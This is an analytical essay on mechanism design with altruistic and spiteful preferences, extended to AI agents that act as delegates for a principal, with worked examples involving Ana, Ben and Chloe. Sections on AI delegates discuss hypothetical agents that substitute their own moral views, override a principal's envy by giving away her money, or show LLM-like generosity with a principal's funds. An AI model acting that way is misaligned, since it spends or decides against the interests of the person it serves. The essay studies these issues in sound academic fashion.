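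If Ben cares about Ana's enjoyment but not her payment, honesty is optimal when he pays Ana's value if he wins and she pays his value divided by 1 + w if she wins. Suppose instead that he cares about her net payoff, and that his value is 0.5, hers is 0.6 and w is 0.2. With the same prices, Ana wins and pays about 0.42, which leaves her with 0.18 and gives Ben a full utility of about 0.04. If he claims the item is worth nothing to him, she pays nothing and his full utility rises to 0.12. No other payments make honesty ex post optimal here either.

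The group usually can't avoid the problem by ignoring care weights when it chooses. It needs to know only the base utilities if it wants to exclude envy, as Harsanyi recommended, or to count each person's base utility once. But people with private care weights may still lie about their base utilities, and a theorem shows that payments usually can't stop them.

The theorem concerns two people choosing between two options. Each person's full utility is their own net payoff plus a care weight times the other's net payoff. Each person privately knows their own tastes and care weight. The care weight can lie anywhere in a range that includes zero, so a person might be selfish. The group's choice doesn't involve chance and depends only on tastes. Payments may depend on everything people report, including their care weights.

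Suppose Ana values the park either 6 or 3 more than the workshop, and in both cases the group's choice depends on Ben's report. Then, under standard assumptions about tastes, no payments make honesty ex post optimal.

**Ben's report about his tastes can't affect Ana's net payoff.** Suppose two versions of Ben have different tastes but the same care weight. Both will report their tastes honestly only if the difference between their full utilities is the same at every care weight. Both will report their care weight honestly only if each one's full utility rises with that weight at a rate equal to Ana's net payoff. If one version's report gave Ana more than the other's, the difference between their full utilities would change as the care weight rose, which the first condition rules out. Ana must therefore get the same net payoff from both reports, except perhaps at a few isolated care weights.

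**No payment to Ana can meet this requirement.** If Ben's report moves the group from the park to the workshop, the mechanism must compensate Ana exactly, paying her 6 if she values the park 6 more than the workshop and 3 if she values it 3 more. But when the group's destination depends only on Ben's report, a selfish Ana will make whichever report brings her more money. To keep her honest, the mechanism must therefore pay her the same amount for either report, and that amount can't be both 6 and 3.

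The second step doesn't depend on whether people are altruistic, envious or concerned with fairness. Under the same conditions, no mechanism can both stop people from affecting one another's payoffs and keep selfish people honest ex post.

The contradiction disappears if everyone knows that the park is worth exactly 6 more to Ana, because the mechanism can then pay her 6 whenever the group goes to the workshop. It also disappears in some trades where the buyer and seller each have only two possible values, because neither person's report decides the outcome for both of the other's possible values. The group can also avoid it by accepting Bayesian honesty, because Ana's payment then has to cancel Ben's influence only on average, which is possible.

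## Payment rules that work when people care about others

If a group only needs honesty to be each person's best choice on average, it can deal with private care weights in two ways. It can choose payments that lead altruistic and spiteful people to report just as selfish people would. Or it can use people's concern for others to persuade them to take part.

### Removing each person's influence on the other

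Suppose Ana owns a bicycle that Ben might buy. It is worth $90 or $50 to Ben, and $30 or $70 to Ana. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. They should trade unless Ben's value is $50 and Ana's is $70. If both are selfish, three prices can keep them honest: $60 when Ben reports $90 and Ana $30, $73 when he reports $90 and she reports $70, and $47 when he reports $50 and she reports $30.

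If the bicycle is worth $90 to Ben, he gains $23.50 on average by being honest and $21.50 by claiming it is worth $50. The lie also cuts Ana's average gain from $16.50 to $8.50. Ben will therefore lie if his care weight on her is below −0.25.

In an externality-free mechanism, my report can't change the payoffs that others can expect, so altruism and spite give me no reason to lie. Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer showed that any payment rule that keeps selfish people honest on average has an essentially equivalent version of this kind, a result that Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2014) summarize in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*. For the bicycle, we can find it in three steps:

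1. Keep the same rule for when to trade, and keep each person's average payment after each of their own reports. Ben still pays $66.50 on average if he reports $90 and $23.50 if he reports $50, so a selfish Ben has the same reasons to be honest.
2. Cancel the effect of Ana's report on Ben. If she reports $30, he always gets the bicycle, which is worth $70 to him on average. If she reports $70, he gets it only when it is worth $90 to him, which is half the time, so his average benefit is $45. He should therefore pay $25 more when she reports $30.
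3. Cancel the effect of Ben's report on Ana. If he reports $90, she always gives up the bicycle, which costs her $50 on average. If he reports $50, she gives it up only when it is worth $30 to her, so her average cost is $15. She should therefore receive $35 more when he reports $90.

| Ben's report | Ana's report | Original price | Ben now pays | Ana now receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $30 | $60 | $79 | $71 |
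| $90 | $70 | $73 | $54 | $54 |
| $50 | $30 | $47 | $36 | $36 |
| $50 | $70 | no sale | $11 | $19 |

Ana and Ben now each gain $12.50 on average, whatever the other reports. If Ben's value is $90, he still earns $2 more by reporting honestly than by lying, and his care weight no longer matters.

Ben pays $8 more than Ana receives in the first case and $8 less in the last, so they need a third party who breaks even on average. Without one, they can use the expected externality mechanism, which Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. Each person receives the average benefit that their report brings the other, or pays the average cost. *Efficient incentives with social preferences* (Daske and March, 2024) reports that Bierbrauer and Netzer showed this mechanism also makes concern for others irrelevant when there are two people. With a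 suitable fixed fee, Ben would pay Ana $75, $50, $40 and $15 in the four cases. But a selfish Ben who values the bicycle at $50 would then lose $2.50 on average, as would a selfish Ana who values it at $70, so either might refuse to take part. Changing the fee would help one of them but hurt the other.

All these payments work only on average. If Ben learned that Ana's value was $30, he would report $50 and pay $36 instead of $79, even if he were selfish. He would also lie if he were only 75% sure that her value was $30. The method also assumes fixed care weights. Someone who dislikes being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, cares how far apart the two end up in each case, even when the averages are equal.

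### Experiments with trade, taxes and auctions

A stricter kind of externality-free mechanism avoids these problems by ensuring that an honest person's payoff never depends on the other person's report, even when both know each other's values. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in an expanded version of the same paper, point out that people then report honestly under nearly all the common models of altruism, fairness and reciprocity, because in those models people prefer more money when taking it doesn't affect anyone else. The theorem in the last section doesn't rule out such a mechanism here, because it concerns a choice between two options, whereas a buyer and seller can vary the quantity they trade. But the stricter requirement can reduce a seller's profit from selfish buyers.

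To see whether this matters in practice, Bierbrauer and colleagues recruited 632 students at the University of Cologne, each for one of five treatments. In the trade treatments, the experimenters paired buyers with sellers and told both of them the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Each student chose a report for each of the four combinations of high and low values and costs, and the experimenters paid them for one combination picked at random.

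The first rule would maximize the seller's average profit if everyone were selfish. Under it, a buyer with a high value who claimed a low one lost only two cents, but when the seller's cost was low, this lie reduced the seller's payoff from 6.65 to 5.52. Of 63 buyers, 8 told the lie when the seller's cost was low and 10 when it was high. Under the externality-free rule, the lie could not hurt the seller, and only 1 of 64 buyers told it when the seller's cost was low and 2 when it was high.

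Sellers still didn't earn more under the externality-free rule. Their average profit was 4.77, compared with 4.82 under the first rule, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The externality-free rule would have been more profitable only if more than 38% of high-value buyers had lied, but about 14% did.

Bierbrauer and colleagues then tried a rule that prevents only the buyer from affecting the seller, not the reverse. It keeps the first rule's quantities and buyer prices but changes what the seller receives. It raised her average profit to 4.90, significantly more than either of the other rules. A designer who knows which lies people are likely to tell can therefore do better by targeting those lies, but this rule may fail if people start telling others.

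In the tax treatments, one person was more productive than the other. Under an ordinary income tax, which is externality-free, each person's tax depends only on their own income. The alternative, proposed by Thomas Piketty in 1993, compares the two people's reports. If both are selfish and honest, Piketty's rule produces a total utility of 7.06, against 6.98 for the ordinary tax. But if the more productive person claims to be less productive, she loses only 0.02, while the other person loses 1.66. The advantage of Piketty's rule disappears if more than about 5% of productive people lie.

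People lied in 21 of 126 decisions under Piketty's rule and in 4 of 126 under the ordinary tax. Average total utility was significantly lower under Piketty's rule (6.78) than under the ordinary tax (6.93). Lying was about as common as in the trade experiment, but each lie did more damage relative to what honesty could gain.

In both experiments, lying cost almost nothing and everyone knew how much it would hurt the other person. The results therefore show that some people will hurt a stranger when it costs them little, but not how many would pay a substantial amount to do so.

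Bartling and Netzer (2016), in *An externality-robust auction*, tested an externality-free version of the second-price auction. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Converting the auction in the same way as the bicycle sale gives the item to the higher bidder and charges each bidder

1/6 + (own bid² − other's bid²) / 2

If I raise my bid, my rival is less likely to win but pays less, and these effects cancel on average. The seller always receives 1/3, which is the average price in a second-price auction with selfish bidders.

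Bartling and Netzer found that people bid more than their values in the ordinary second-price auction, while in the externality-free version, which removes the motive for spite, the average bid equalled the average value. But the two auctions were equally efficient, so removing that motive did not make the item more likely to go to the person who valued it most. The ordinary auction also has the advantage that honesty is a dominant strategy for selfish bidders, whereas in the externality-free version a bidder has to rely on the others being honest and on her estimate of their values.

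### Which totals a group can maximize without outside money

The expected externality mechanism maximizes the sum of base utilities. A group might prefer to maximize the sum of full utilities, but then its choice would depend on people's care weights, so it would have to give people a reason to report those weights honestly.

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between a concert, worth 4 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and a match, worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Everyone knows that Ana is selfish, but only Ben knows whether his care weight on her is 0 or 0.5. If he is selfish, the match has the higher sum of full utilities, 5 to 4, but if he cares about her, the concert does, 6 to 5. The group therefore has to ask him whether he cares, and may pay him if he says he does.

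If Ben is selfish, he will lie to get any payment above 5. If he cares about Ana, the match gives him 5, while the concert gives him 0.5 × 4 = 2 plus the payment. When Ana provides the money, each unit is worth only half a unit to him because he regrets taking it from her. He would then need at least 6 to be honest, which is enough to make a selfish Ben lie, so no payment from Ana works. A payment of 4 from an outsider would work.

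Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, studies two people whose tastes and care weights are private. He considers rules for choosing an outcome that respect unanimous preferences, respond to people's tastes and treat the two people in broadly similar ways. His requirement, strong Bayesian implementation, is that payments between the two can make honesty best for each person on average, for any probabilities of the various tastes and care weights. The payments may depend on these probabilities, but the rule may not. He proves that a rule can meet this requirement only if it maximizes the sum of base utilities, and that the payments must then take the form of the expected externality mechanism.

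The example shows part of the reason. When all payments go from one person to the other, Ben has a reason to lie if an increase in his care weight moves the group to an outcome with a lower expected total of base utilities. Maximizing full utilities often requires such a move, because the more Ben cares about Ana, the more her interests count.

Daske also shows that the group could implement almost any rule if it could use outside money or throw money away, or if everyone's care weights were common knowledge. His theorem is therefore about what a group needs in order to count full utilities, not whether it should count them. A group that thinks Ben's concern for Ana deserves weight may decide that it is worth using outside money or throwing money away, or it may learn how much he cares in some other way.

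The theorem doesn't show that the sum of base utilities is a fair total either. Daske measures these utilities in money, so an outcome counts for more if it benefits someone who would pay more for it, perhaps because that person is rich. He also assumes that people want others to have more, or less, of what those others want, so his model can't represent a hope like Gandhi's that Bundy will find salvation. The theorem gives no reason to ignore such hopes.

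### A game that pays people to take part

Ana and Ben can use the expected externality mechanism without outside money, but a selfish Ben who values the bicycle at $50 would refuse. Daske and March solve this problem for any group of three or more by adding a second game that everyone wants to play. In their simplest example, two people are each either selfish or altruistic, with equal probability, and an altruist puts a care weight of 0.5 on the other's money. Both report their type, and each receives or pays the following number of dollars:

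| | Other reports selfish | Other reports altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Report selfish | −1 | +2 |
| Report altruistic | −2 | +1 |

A selfish person gains 50 cents on average by being honest and loses 50 cents by claiming to be altruistic. An honest altruist loses 50 cents on average but gives the other person $1.50, which is worth 75 cents to her, so she comes out 25 cents ahead. If she claimed to be selfish, she would gain 50 cents but cost the other person $1.50, leaving her 25 cents worse off. Both types therefore want to play and to be honest.

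The two players together pay $2 when both are selfish and receive $2 when both are altruistic. A third person, Chloe, can collect and pay out these amounts and break even on average. If neither player cares about Chloe's money, she can also charge each of them ten cents. Even an altruist, who regrets the other player's fee as well as her own, still gains ten cents, and Chloe earns 20 cents on average.

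Now suppose Ana and Ben play this game at ten times the stakes when they trade the bicycle, and Chloe charges each of them $1. A selfish Ben who values the bicycle at $50 loses $2.50 on the trade but gains $4 from the game, so he takes part. The same is true for a selfish Ana who values it at $70. An altruist with either of these valuations is willing to trade even without the game, because she also cares about the other person's average gain of $12.50. So all three agree to take part, and the payments among them balance in every case.

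The same idea works when care weights can take any value in a range. If Ben reports a care weight r on Ana, Chloe pays him

(average of w²) − r² + 2 × (Ana's reported weight − its average)

where w is Ben's true care weight, and Ana's payment has the same form. Ben's report therefore adds 2 × (r − average of w) to Ana's expected payment. His full utility is highest when r equals w, whatever Ana reports, and his expected gain is then

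(variance of w) + (w − average of w)²

This is positive whenever there is some uncertainty about his care weight. If everyone already knew the weight, both terms would be zero.

No such game can work for two people on their own. Each of them values their own dollar more than the other's, so each would have to expect to gain money. But any money Ben gains must come from Ana, so they can't both be right.

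For larger groups, Daske and March use expected externality payments between every pair of people to choose the outcome, and a similar game to persuade everyone to join. The two parts don't interfere with each other, because people's care weights don't affect their best reports in the first part. The designer can make everyone willing to take part by raising the stakes of the game, however much some expect to lose from the first part.

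### What the money pump assumes

In economics, a money pump is a scheme that extracts money from people at no risk to the person running it. Chloe bears some risk in the game above, but she could let an outsider organize it in return for half her fees, and the outsider would bear no risk. Money pumps usually exploit inconsistent preferences or mistaken beliefs, but this one works on people whose preferences are consistent and who correctly estimate their chances.

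The game relies on several strong assumptions. People must care about the payments that others receive from it, and must learn what everyone ends up with. Daske and March cite recent experiments in which some people applied their concern for others to only part of what was at stake. An altruist who ignored the other player's payments would have no reason to report her concern honestly. People must also be willing to take risks with money and able to pay whatever they lose, which becomes less likely as the stakes rise. If care weights vary only slightly, the game produces little gain per dollar at stake, so the stakes must be very high.

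The result also guarantees a Pareto-efficient outcome only if every care weight is small enough. The limit is 1/(2n − 3) for a group of n people, or one third for a group of three. Above this limit, two people who are very fond of a third might want to give that person money without end, if each could get the other to give as well. The strongly altruistic students in the Zurich experiment had care weights well above the limit when they had more than the stranger.

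Reciprocity requires a different method. As Daske and March explain, Bierbrauer and Netzer's method can produce voluntary and efficient agreements by letting people choose from extra reports that nobody is expected to use. Having these options changes how kind an honest report seems. For example, if Ben could have chosen a report that hurt Ana, she may see his honesty as kind. The method works only if everyone is known to return kindness, so it fails if even one person might be selfish.

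### Is it acceptable to profit from people's feelings?

One can defend the game because it deceives no one and everyone who joins expects to be better off by their own standards, including their concern for others. Daske and March compare it to a school fundraiser that offers a prize for the best-dressed guest. The contest draws people who enjoy it but might otherwise have stayed home to avoid donating, and the school gets its money.

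But the game creates no money. Before fees, it moves an average of 50 cents from each altruist to each selfish player, and altruists get the satisfaction of having helped in return. A group that counts full utilities will see a gain for both, while one that counts only base utilities will see a transfer from altruists to selfish players. The choice between these totals therefore affects whether the game counts as an improvement.

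Who keeps the fees also matters. Ana and Ben need the game to complete a sale that creates $25 of value on average, and Chloe's $2 is a modest price for that. An outsider could run the same game with no sale attached, at stakes as high as the players can afford, and collect money from them without producing anything. The players' consent is a weaker defence of that version, particularly if they haven't understood that altruists lose money on average.

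A similar game works with spiteful people, who gain satisfaction when their reports harm others. Harsanyi would exclude this satisfaction from the group's total. The organizer would then be charging people for the chance to hurt one another, and their willingness to pay would not justify running the game.

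## Giving an AI agent a person's concern for others

Daske and March's payment rules require Ben to report how much he cares about Ana. An AI agent that reports for him has to know this too. Such an agent is a delegate, and the person it acts for is its principal. A delegate might choose a plan for its principal, negotiate, bid or vote. Some of these tasks require Ben's base utilities, and others require his full utilities.

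### Which utility a delegate needs

Suppose Ben lets his delegate decide where he and Ana will spend Saturday. With a care weight of 0.5 on Ana, his full utility is 5 for the park and 4 for the workshop. The delegate needs these full utilities for this task, because if it had only his base utilities of 2 and 4, it would book the workshop even though he prefers the park.

Now suppose all three friends have delegates, and a computer adds up their reports. If Ben's delegate reports 5 and 4, the park wins by 11 to 9 and Ana's utility counts 1.5 times. To count everyone once, the group needs Ben's base utilities, which his delegate can't work out from 5 and 4 alone. The delegate should therefore store Ben's base utilities and care weights separately and combine them only when a task requires it.

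Ben may also have a view about what the group ought to do. He might prefer the park, even allowing for Ana's pleasure, but think the friends should go to the workshop because Chloe hasn't had her way for a month. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preferences that include such moral and social considerations all-things-considered preferences. If Ben has made such a judgment, his delegate should follow it, because he has already taken his own and Ana's enjoyment into account. But often he won't have made one, and a delegate that made it for him would be acting on its own moral views.

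Ben's full utility also leaves Chloe out, and giving an AI agent one person's concern for others doesn't make it considerate to people that person ignores. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone affected. A delegate that booked the park for all three friends would be directly aligned with Ben, but it would lower Chloe's base utility by 5 units.

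A designer can instead choose the machine's care weights directly. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) add other people's expected future welfare, weighted by "caring coefficients", to an agent's reward. In their example, the agent and a man called Bob can both take a short cut through Alice's garden. Each step lowers the walker's reward by 1, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. With a coefficient of 1 on Alice, the agent takes the longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence, which makes Bob take the longer path too. If Bob would have trampled the flowers only once, the agent loses 50 to save Alice 20, so too much concern for her lowers total welfare.

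Alamdari and colleagues also describe a reward that penalizes the agent for making others worse off but gives it no credit for making them better off. This would suit a delegate whose principal doesn't want it to harm strangers or to spend his money helping them.

### What Ben's choices leave open

To store Ben's base utilities and care weight separately, the delegate first has to find out what they are. Let d be his base utility for the park minus his base utility for the workshop, and w his care weight on Ana. Going to the park instead of the workshop gives her 6 more units, so the difference between his full utilities is

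d + 6w = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values satisfy it:

| Care weight on Ana (w) | Ben's own preference for the park (d) | His choice if Ana moves away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | Workshop |
| 0 | 1 | Park |
| −0.5 | 4 | Park |

Ben may care about Ana, he may simply like parks, or he may like parks so much that he goes even though he resents her enjoyment. His choices will be the same in all three cases as long as she comes along and gets the same 6 units.

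Observing Ben on more Saturdays with Ana would provide no evidence about whether he cares about her or just likes parks. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the most common model of imperfect choice in AI alignment. If β is 1, Ben chooses the park on 73% of Saturdays with Ana in either case.

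Saturdays without her are much more informative. Ben chooses the park on only 12% of them if he cares about her, but on 73% if he likes parks. If a delegate starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, it should be 77% sure that he cares about her after he goes to the workshop alone once, and 97% sure after he does so three times in a row.

However, Ben might like parks only when he has company. To test this, the delegate needs a case in which Ana still comes but gains less from the park. Suppose she hurts her ankle, so the park is worth only 2 to her. If Ben's care weight is 0.5, he now prefers the workshop, because d + 2w is −1. If he only enjoys walking with her, he still prefers the park. Another test is to let Ana go to the park with someone else. If she would enjoy it just as much, Ben will happily go to the workshop, provided he cares about her enjoyment rather than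 her company.

Neither test shows whether he cares about Ana's utility or about his own idea of what is good for her. The delegate can tell which it is by seeing what he does when her tastes change. If she comes to prefer the workshop and he keeps taking her to the park for the fresh air, his concern is paternalistic. The delegate could also ask him, which is quicker, although people may describe themselves as more generous than they are.

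### What preference-based training collects

Developers train many AI systems on people's stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers. Developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will choose, then train the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish all-things-considered preferences from two other kinds that people might mean when they talk about adding up preferences. Welfare preferences concern only what is good for the person who has them. Elicited preferences are whatever people report when a developer asks, and might not match either of the other two.

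For example, suppose an assistant asks the three friends which plan they prefer. Ana thinks about her own day and answers "park". Ben thinks about Ana's day as well as his own and gives the same answer. Chloe answers "workshop", so the park wins by two votes to one. If each had considered only their own enjoyment, Ben would have chosen the workshop, which would have won. If all three had asked what was fair, they might have agreed that it was Chloe's turn and chosen the workshop unanimously. The vote for the park therefore reflects neither their welfare nor their considered judgments.

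Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case with a similar problem. Developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total of these answers may be a good guide to the users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out whether the copying is lawful or fair to the writers.

RLHF usually pools the judgments of many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, which uses people's rankings but not the strength of their preferences. If most raters don't notice an insult aimed at a minority, the few who do will be outvoted, even if the insult hurts them badly.

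Elicited preferences are still often the best evidence available, and for a narrow task such as planning a trip, people can usually say how they would trade cost against comfort. Many RLHF questions also ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they want, so their judgments can teach a model a standard of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should treat elicited preferences as information about what matters and combine them in a way that suits the question. They suggest giving copyright holders a veto over copying, or selecting raters from the people most exposed to a harm.

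They would also align a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance that society agrees on, not simply with its user's preferences. They argue partly that social pressure can shape how much people care about one another. If Ben gives way to Ana because he grew up believing that his wishes don't matter, a care weight of 0.5 may predict his choices perfectly, but he might reject that weight on reflection. They say a good assistant would admit its uncertainty and not assume that what Ben wants in one situation is what he wants in another. That would be sensible when Ana moves away, but the assistant would still have to learn where Ben wants to go.

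### Envy and pride

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine, if it served an altruist, would help the people she cares about, because that is what she wants. It is less clear what the machine should do for an envious or proud person.

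Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes envy as unhappiness at being worse off than someone else, and pride as happiness at being better off. Both, like sadism, give people a reason to want others to do worse, so he suggests that machines might give both little or no weight. In talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposed to "zero out" both, along with sadism.

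Russell points out a difficulty with this idea, which is that someone who cares a lot but is also envious may look just like someone who cares a little. We can check this with a simple formula. Let f be Alice's base utility, g Bob's, c how much she cares about him and e how much she envies him. Then her full utility is

f + cg − e(g − f) = (1 + e)f + (c − e)g

Dividing by 1 + e doesn't change her choices, and it leaves a care weight of (c − e)/(1 + e) on Bob. This weight is 0.5 if c is 0.8 and e is 0.2, and also if c is 0.5 and she feels no envy. A machine can't tell which case is true from her choices alone, but if it ignores envy, it should use a weight of 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

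Suppose the machine can take 0.6 units from Alice to give Bob 1. Alice would refuse, because her envy lowers the weight she puts on Bob's gain from 0.8 to 0.5. A machine that ignored her envy would use 0.8 and make the gift anyway. That may be right for a planner who serves everyone, but it is a strange way for a delegate to treat the person it represents.

If Alice cares less about people who are better off than she is, the machine can't conclude that she envies them. The strongly altruistic Zurich students cared less about richer people. An e of about 0.56 towards richer people would explain the drop from 0.86 to 0.19, but so would a belief that they need less help.

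Russell also worries about ignoring envy and pride, because they may be essential to self-esteem. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists evil individuals' preferences and the desire for relative standing among the open problems for his approach. He does answer the objection that a machine that learns about people's preferences by watching them would come to behave like them. The machine need not behave as they do, so it could learn that Alice is envious without becoming envious itself.

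### One machine for several people

When a machine serves more than one person, people have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people without knowing what they want. In the main version, each person first demonstrates their preferences by doing a task. The robot then infers their utilities as best it can and acts to maximize the sum.

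Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that splits ten hours a week between gardening and repairs. Ana wants 8 hours of gardening, and Ben wants 4. Each does the work for a week while the robot watches, and the robot then copies the average of their splits. If both work the split they want, the robot gardens for 6 hours. But if Ben does no gardening during his week, the average is (8 + 0)/2 = 4 hours, which is what he wants.

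Fickinger and colleagues show that people can exaggerate in this way under a widely used family of learning methods, which match the average features of the demonstrations. Their algorithm finds the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation can't be relied on to keep people honest. In an earlier paper of the same name, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested a similar algorithm on a simulated grid. In that test, a person did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes, but not when their tastes were very different.

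Changing the learning method doesn't, in general, stop people from manipulating the robot through their demonstrations. A version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that allows for chance applies whenever demonstrations matter only through their effect on the robot. It shows that the only methods people can't manipulate are those that let one person choose, limit the robot to two possible outcomes, or pick at random among methods of these two kinds.

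Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to collect demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. If Ben has to live with the results of his own week of work, he is worse off if he neglects the garden. Let β be how much he cares about the demonstration compared with the robot's later work. If a single choice can be worth any whole number from 0 to M, then by lying Ben loses at least β in the demonstration and gains at most M from the robot's later work, so he will be honest whenever β is greater than M.

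This guarantee disappears when people can lie by very small amounts. Suppose Ben is selfish and his loss is the squared distance from his ideal of 4 hours. If β is 1, he does best by gardening for 3.2 hours, and if β is 10, for 3.9 hours. He never becomes completely honest as β grows, but his exaggeration soon becomes too small to matter.

Even a moderate β can encourage honest voting. Suppose Ben values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other two voters has picked his second choice and the other his third. If he votes for his favourite, the three options tie and he gets 0.33 on average. If he votes for his second choice, it wins and he gets 0.4. But if he also receives the option he votes for, voting honestly gives him 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while lying gives him 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Among all possible sets of three utilities that add up to 1, the share for which lying can be worthwhile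 falls from one third to one ninth.

Demonstrations can also fail to reveal a good compromise. If Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore let people take turns choosing, and carry out each person's choice only if that person hasn't picked it before. People who prefer rewards sooner will choose options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. With M options, the ratio of the best possible total to the robot's expected total grows no faster than √(M log M).

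The remedy works best when the robot's later work matters little to Ben compared with the demonstration. Usually the later work will matter far more to him, because a household might watch him garden for a week and then use the robot for ten years.

Honesty also doesn't remove double counting. Suppose Ben puts a care weight of 0.5 on Ana, and her loss is also the square of the distance from her ideal. Taking her wishes into account, he wants 5.3 hours of gardening. If he honestly demonstrates this, the robot averages it with Ana's 8 and gardens for 6.7 hours instead of 6. Avoiding this requires knowing why he gardens, which is the identification problem again.

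### Language models' own generosity

A delegate built on a large language model also brings tendencies from its training. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and Matthew Jackson, versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played standard games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. Where the chatbots differed from typical human players, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. The researchers estimated that the chatbots acted as if maximizing an average of their own and the other player's payoffs. Weighting the two payoffs equally amounts to a care weight of 1, higher than that of even the most generous Zurich students.

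OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so these results may not describe current ones. The chatbots' choices also changed when the researchers described the same situation differently. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) questions how robust earlier results are when experimenters tell a model to adopt a persona. It proposes testing each model with different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and with neutral rewordings of the same task. If a neutral rewording changes how a model divides the money, a single care weight describes that model poorly.

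A care weight of 1 would be a serious fault in a delegate that handles Ben's money, because the delegate would be indifferent between keeping a dollar for him and giving it to a stranger. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people consider acceptable when a model acts for someone in dictator and ultimatum games. When the model decides how to divide the money, people think it should be neither stingy nor too generous. They don't object to a model that enforces fairness when it responds to someone else's offer. Ben may want his own delegate to be more or less generous than these general norms suggest, sometimes for strategic reasons.

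*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) tested how well language models can imitate particular people. Joon Sung Park and co-authors interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents predicted people's answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The agents did less well in economic games, including the dictator game, where the correlation with people's choices was 0.66 after a similar adjustment for people's own consistency. Newer models may do better, but these games again involve strangers. To test whether a delegate understands Ben's concern for Ana, we would have to show it his choices when she is there and see whether it predicts his choices when she isn't.

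Until the agent has seen such a case, its answer depends on what it assumed at the start. Suppose its training leads it to expect generosity, so it is 90% sure that Ben goes to the park for Ana's sake and 10% sure that he simply likes parks. Seeing him go with her on fifty more Saturdays will leave it at 90%. If Ben then goes alone, the agent should still be 59% sure that he had been going for Ana's sake. It should conclude that he probably just likes parks only after he goes alone a second time. It could find out sooner by asking him where he would go without her.

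## Collective choices made through AI agents

Even if an agent understood Ben perfectly, he might do better by giving it goals that differ from his own, because other people and their agents respond to what his agent is likely to do. A group that adds up what everyone's agents report also has to decide whose goals to include in the total.

### Choosing which agent to send

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each seller has a delegate that decides how much to sell and knows the other delegate's instructions. If each delegate maximizes its own seller's profit, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns its seller 16.

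Now suppose the first seller instructs her delegate to maximize her profit minus a third of her rival's, which is a care weight of −1/3. The delegate's best output is then 6 − q₂/3, compared with 6 − q₂/2 for a profit-maximizer, so it sells more for any given q₂. The rival's delegate knows this and cuts back. She sells 4.8 units and he sells 3.6, at a price of 3.6. She may feel no spite at all, but the spiteful delegate makes her more money:

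| First seller's profit | Rival's delegate maximizes profit | Rival's delegate is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Her delegate maximizes profit | 16 | 12.96 |
| Her delegate is spiteful | 17.28 | 13.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better with a spiteful delegate whatever the other does, but both earn less when both send one than when neither does. Letting them choose other weights doesn't help. Neither seller can gain by changing only its own weight when both weights are −1/3, or when they are −1 and 0, which gives the first seller 18 and the second 9. In all such combinations, the sellers earn a total of 27, instead of the 32 they would earn with two profit-maximizing delegates.

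Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers in 1985 and Steven Sklivas in 1987 applied it to firms, where owners choose what to reward managers for. *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Kockesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) studies the advantage players can gain from caring about relative payoffs, including relative profits in markets like this one.

An owner gains from giving her delegate spiteful instructions only if her rival knows about them and believes them. If he thinks her delegate maximizes profit, his delegate will still sell 4 units. Her spiteful delegate will sell 4.67, the price will fall to 3.33 and she will earn 15.56, which is less than 16. An owner of an AI agent might show a rival one set of instructions and run another, so the rival would need some way to check which set the agent is running.

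It also isn't always best for a delegate to act spitefully. Suppose the sellers offer different products and compete by setting prices, and each sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (the other's price). Two profit-maximizing delegates both charge 4, and each seller earns 32. If one delegate instead puts a care weight of +1/3 on the rival's profit, it charges more, the rival's delegate raises its price too, and the caring delegate's seller earns 32.13. If both delegates use this care weight, each seller earns 33.75. Kindness helps here because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own, whereas in the first market the rival backs off when a delegate is aggressive.

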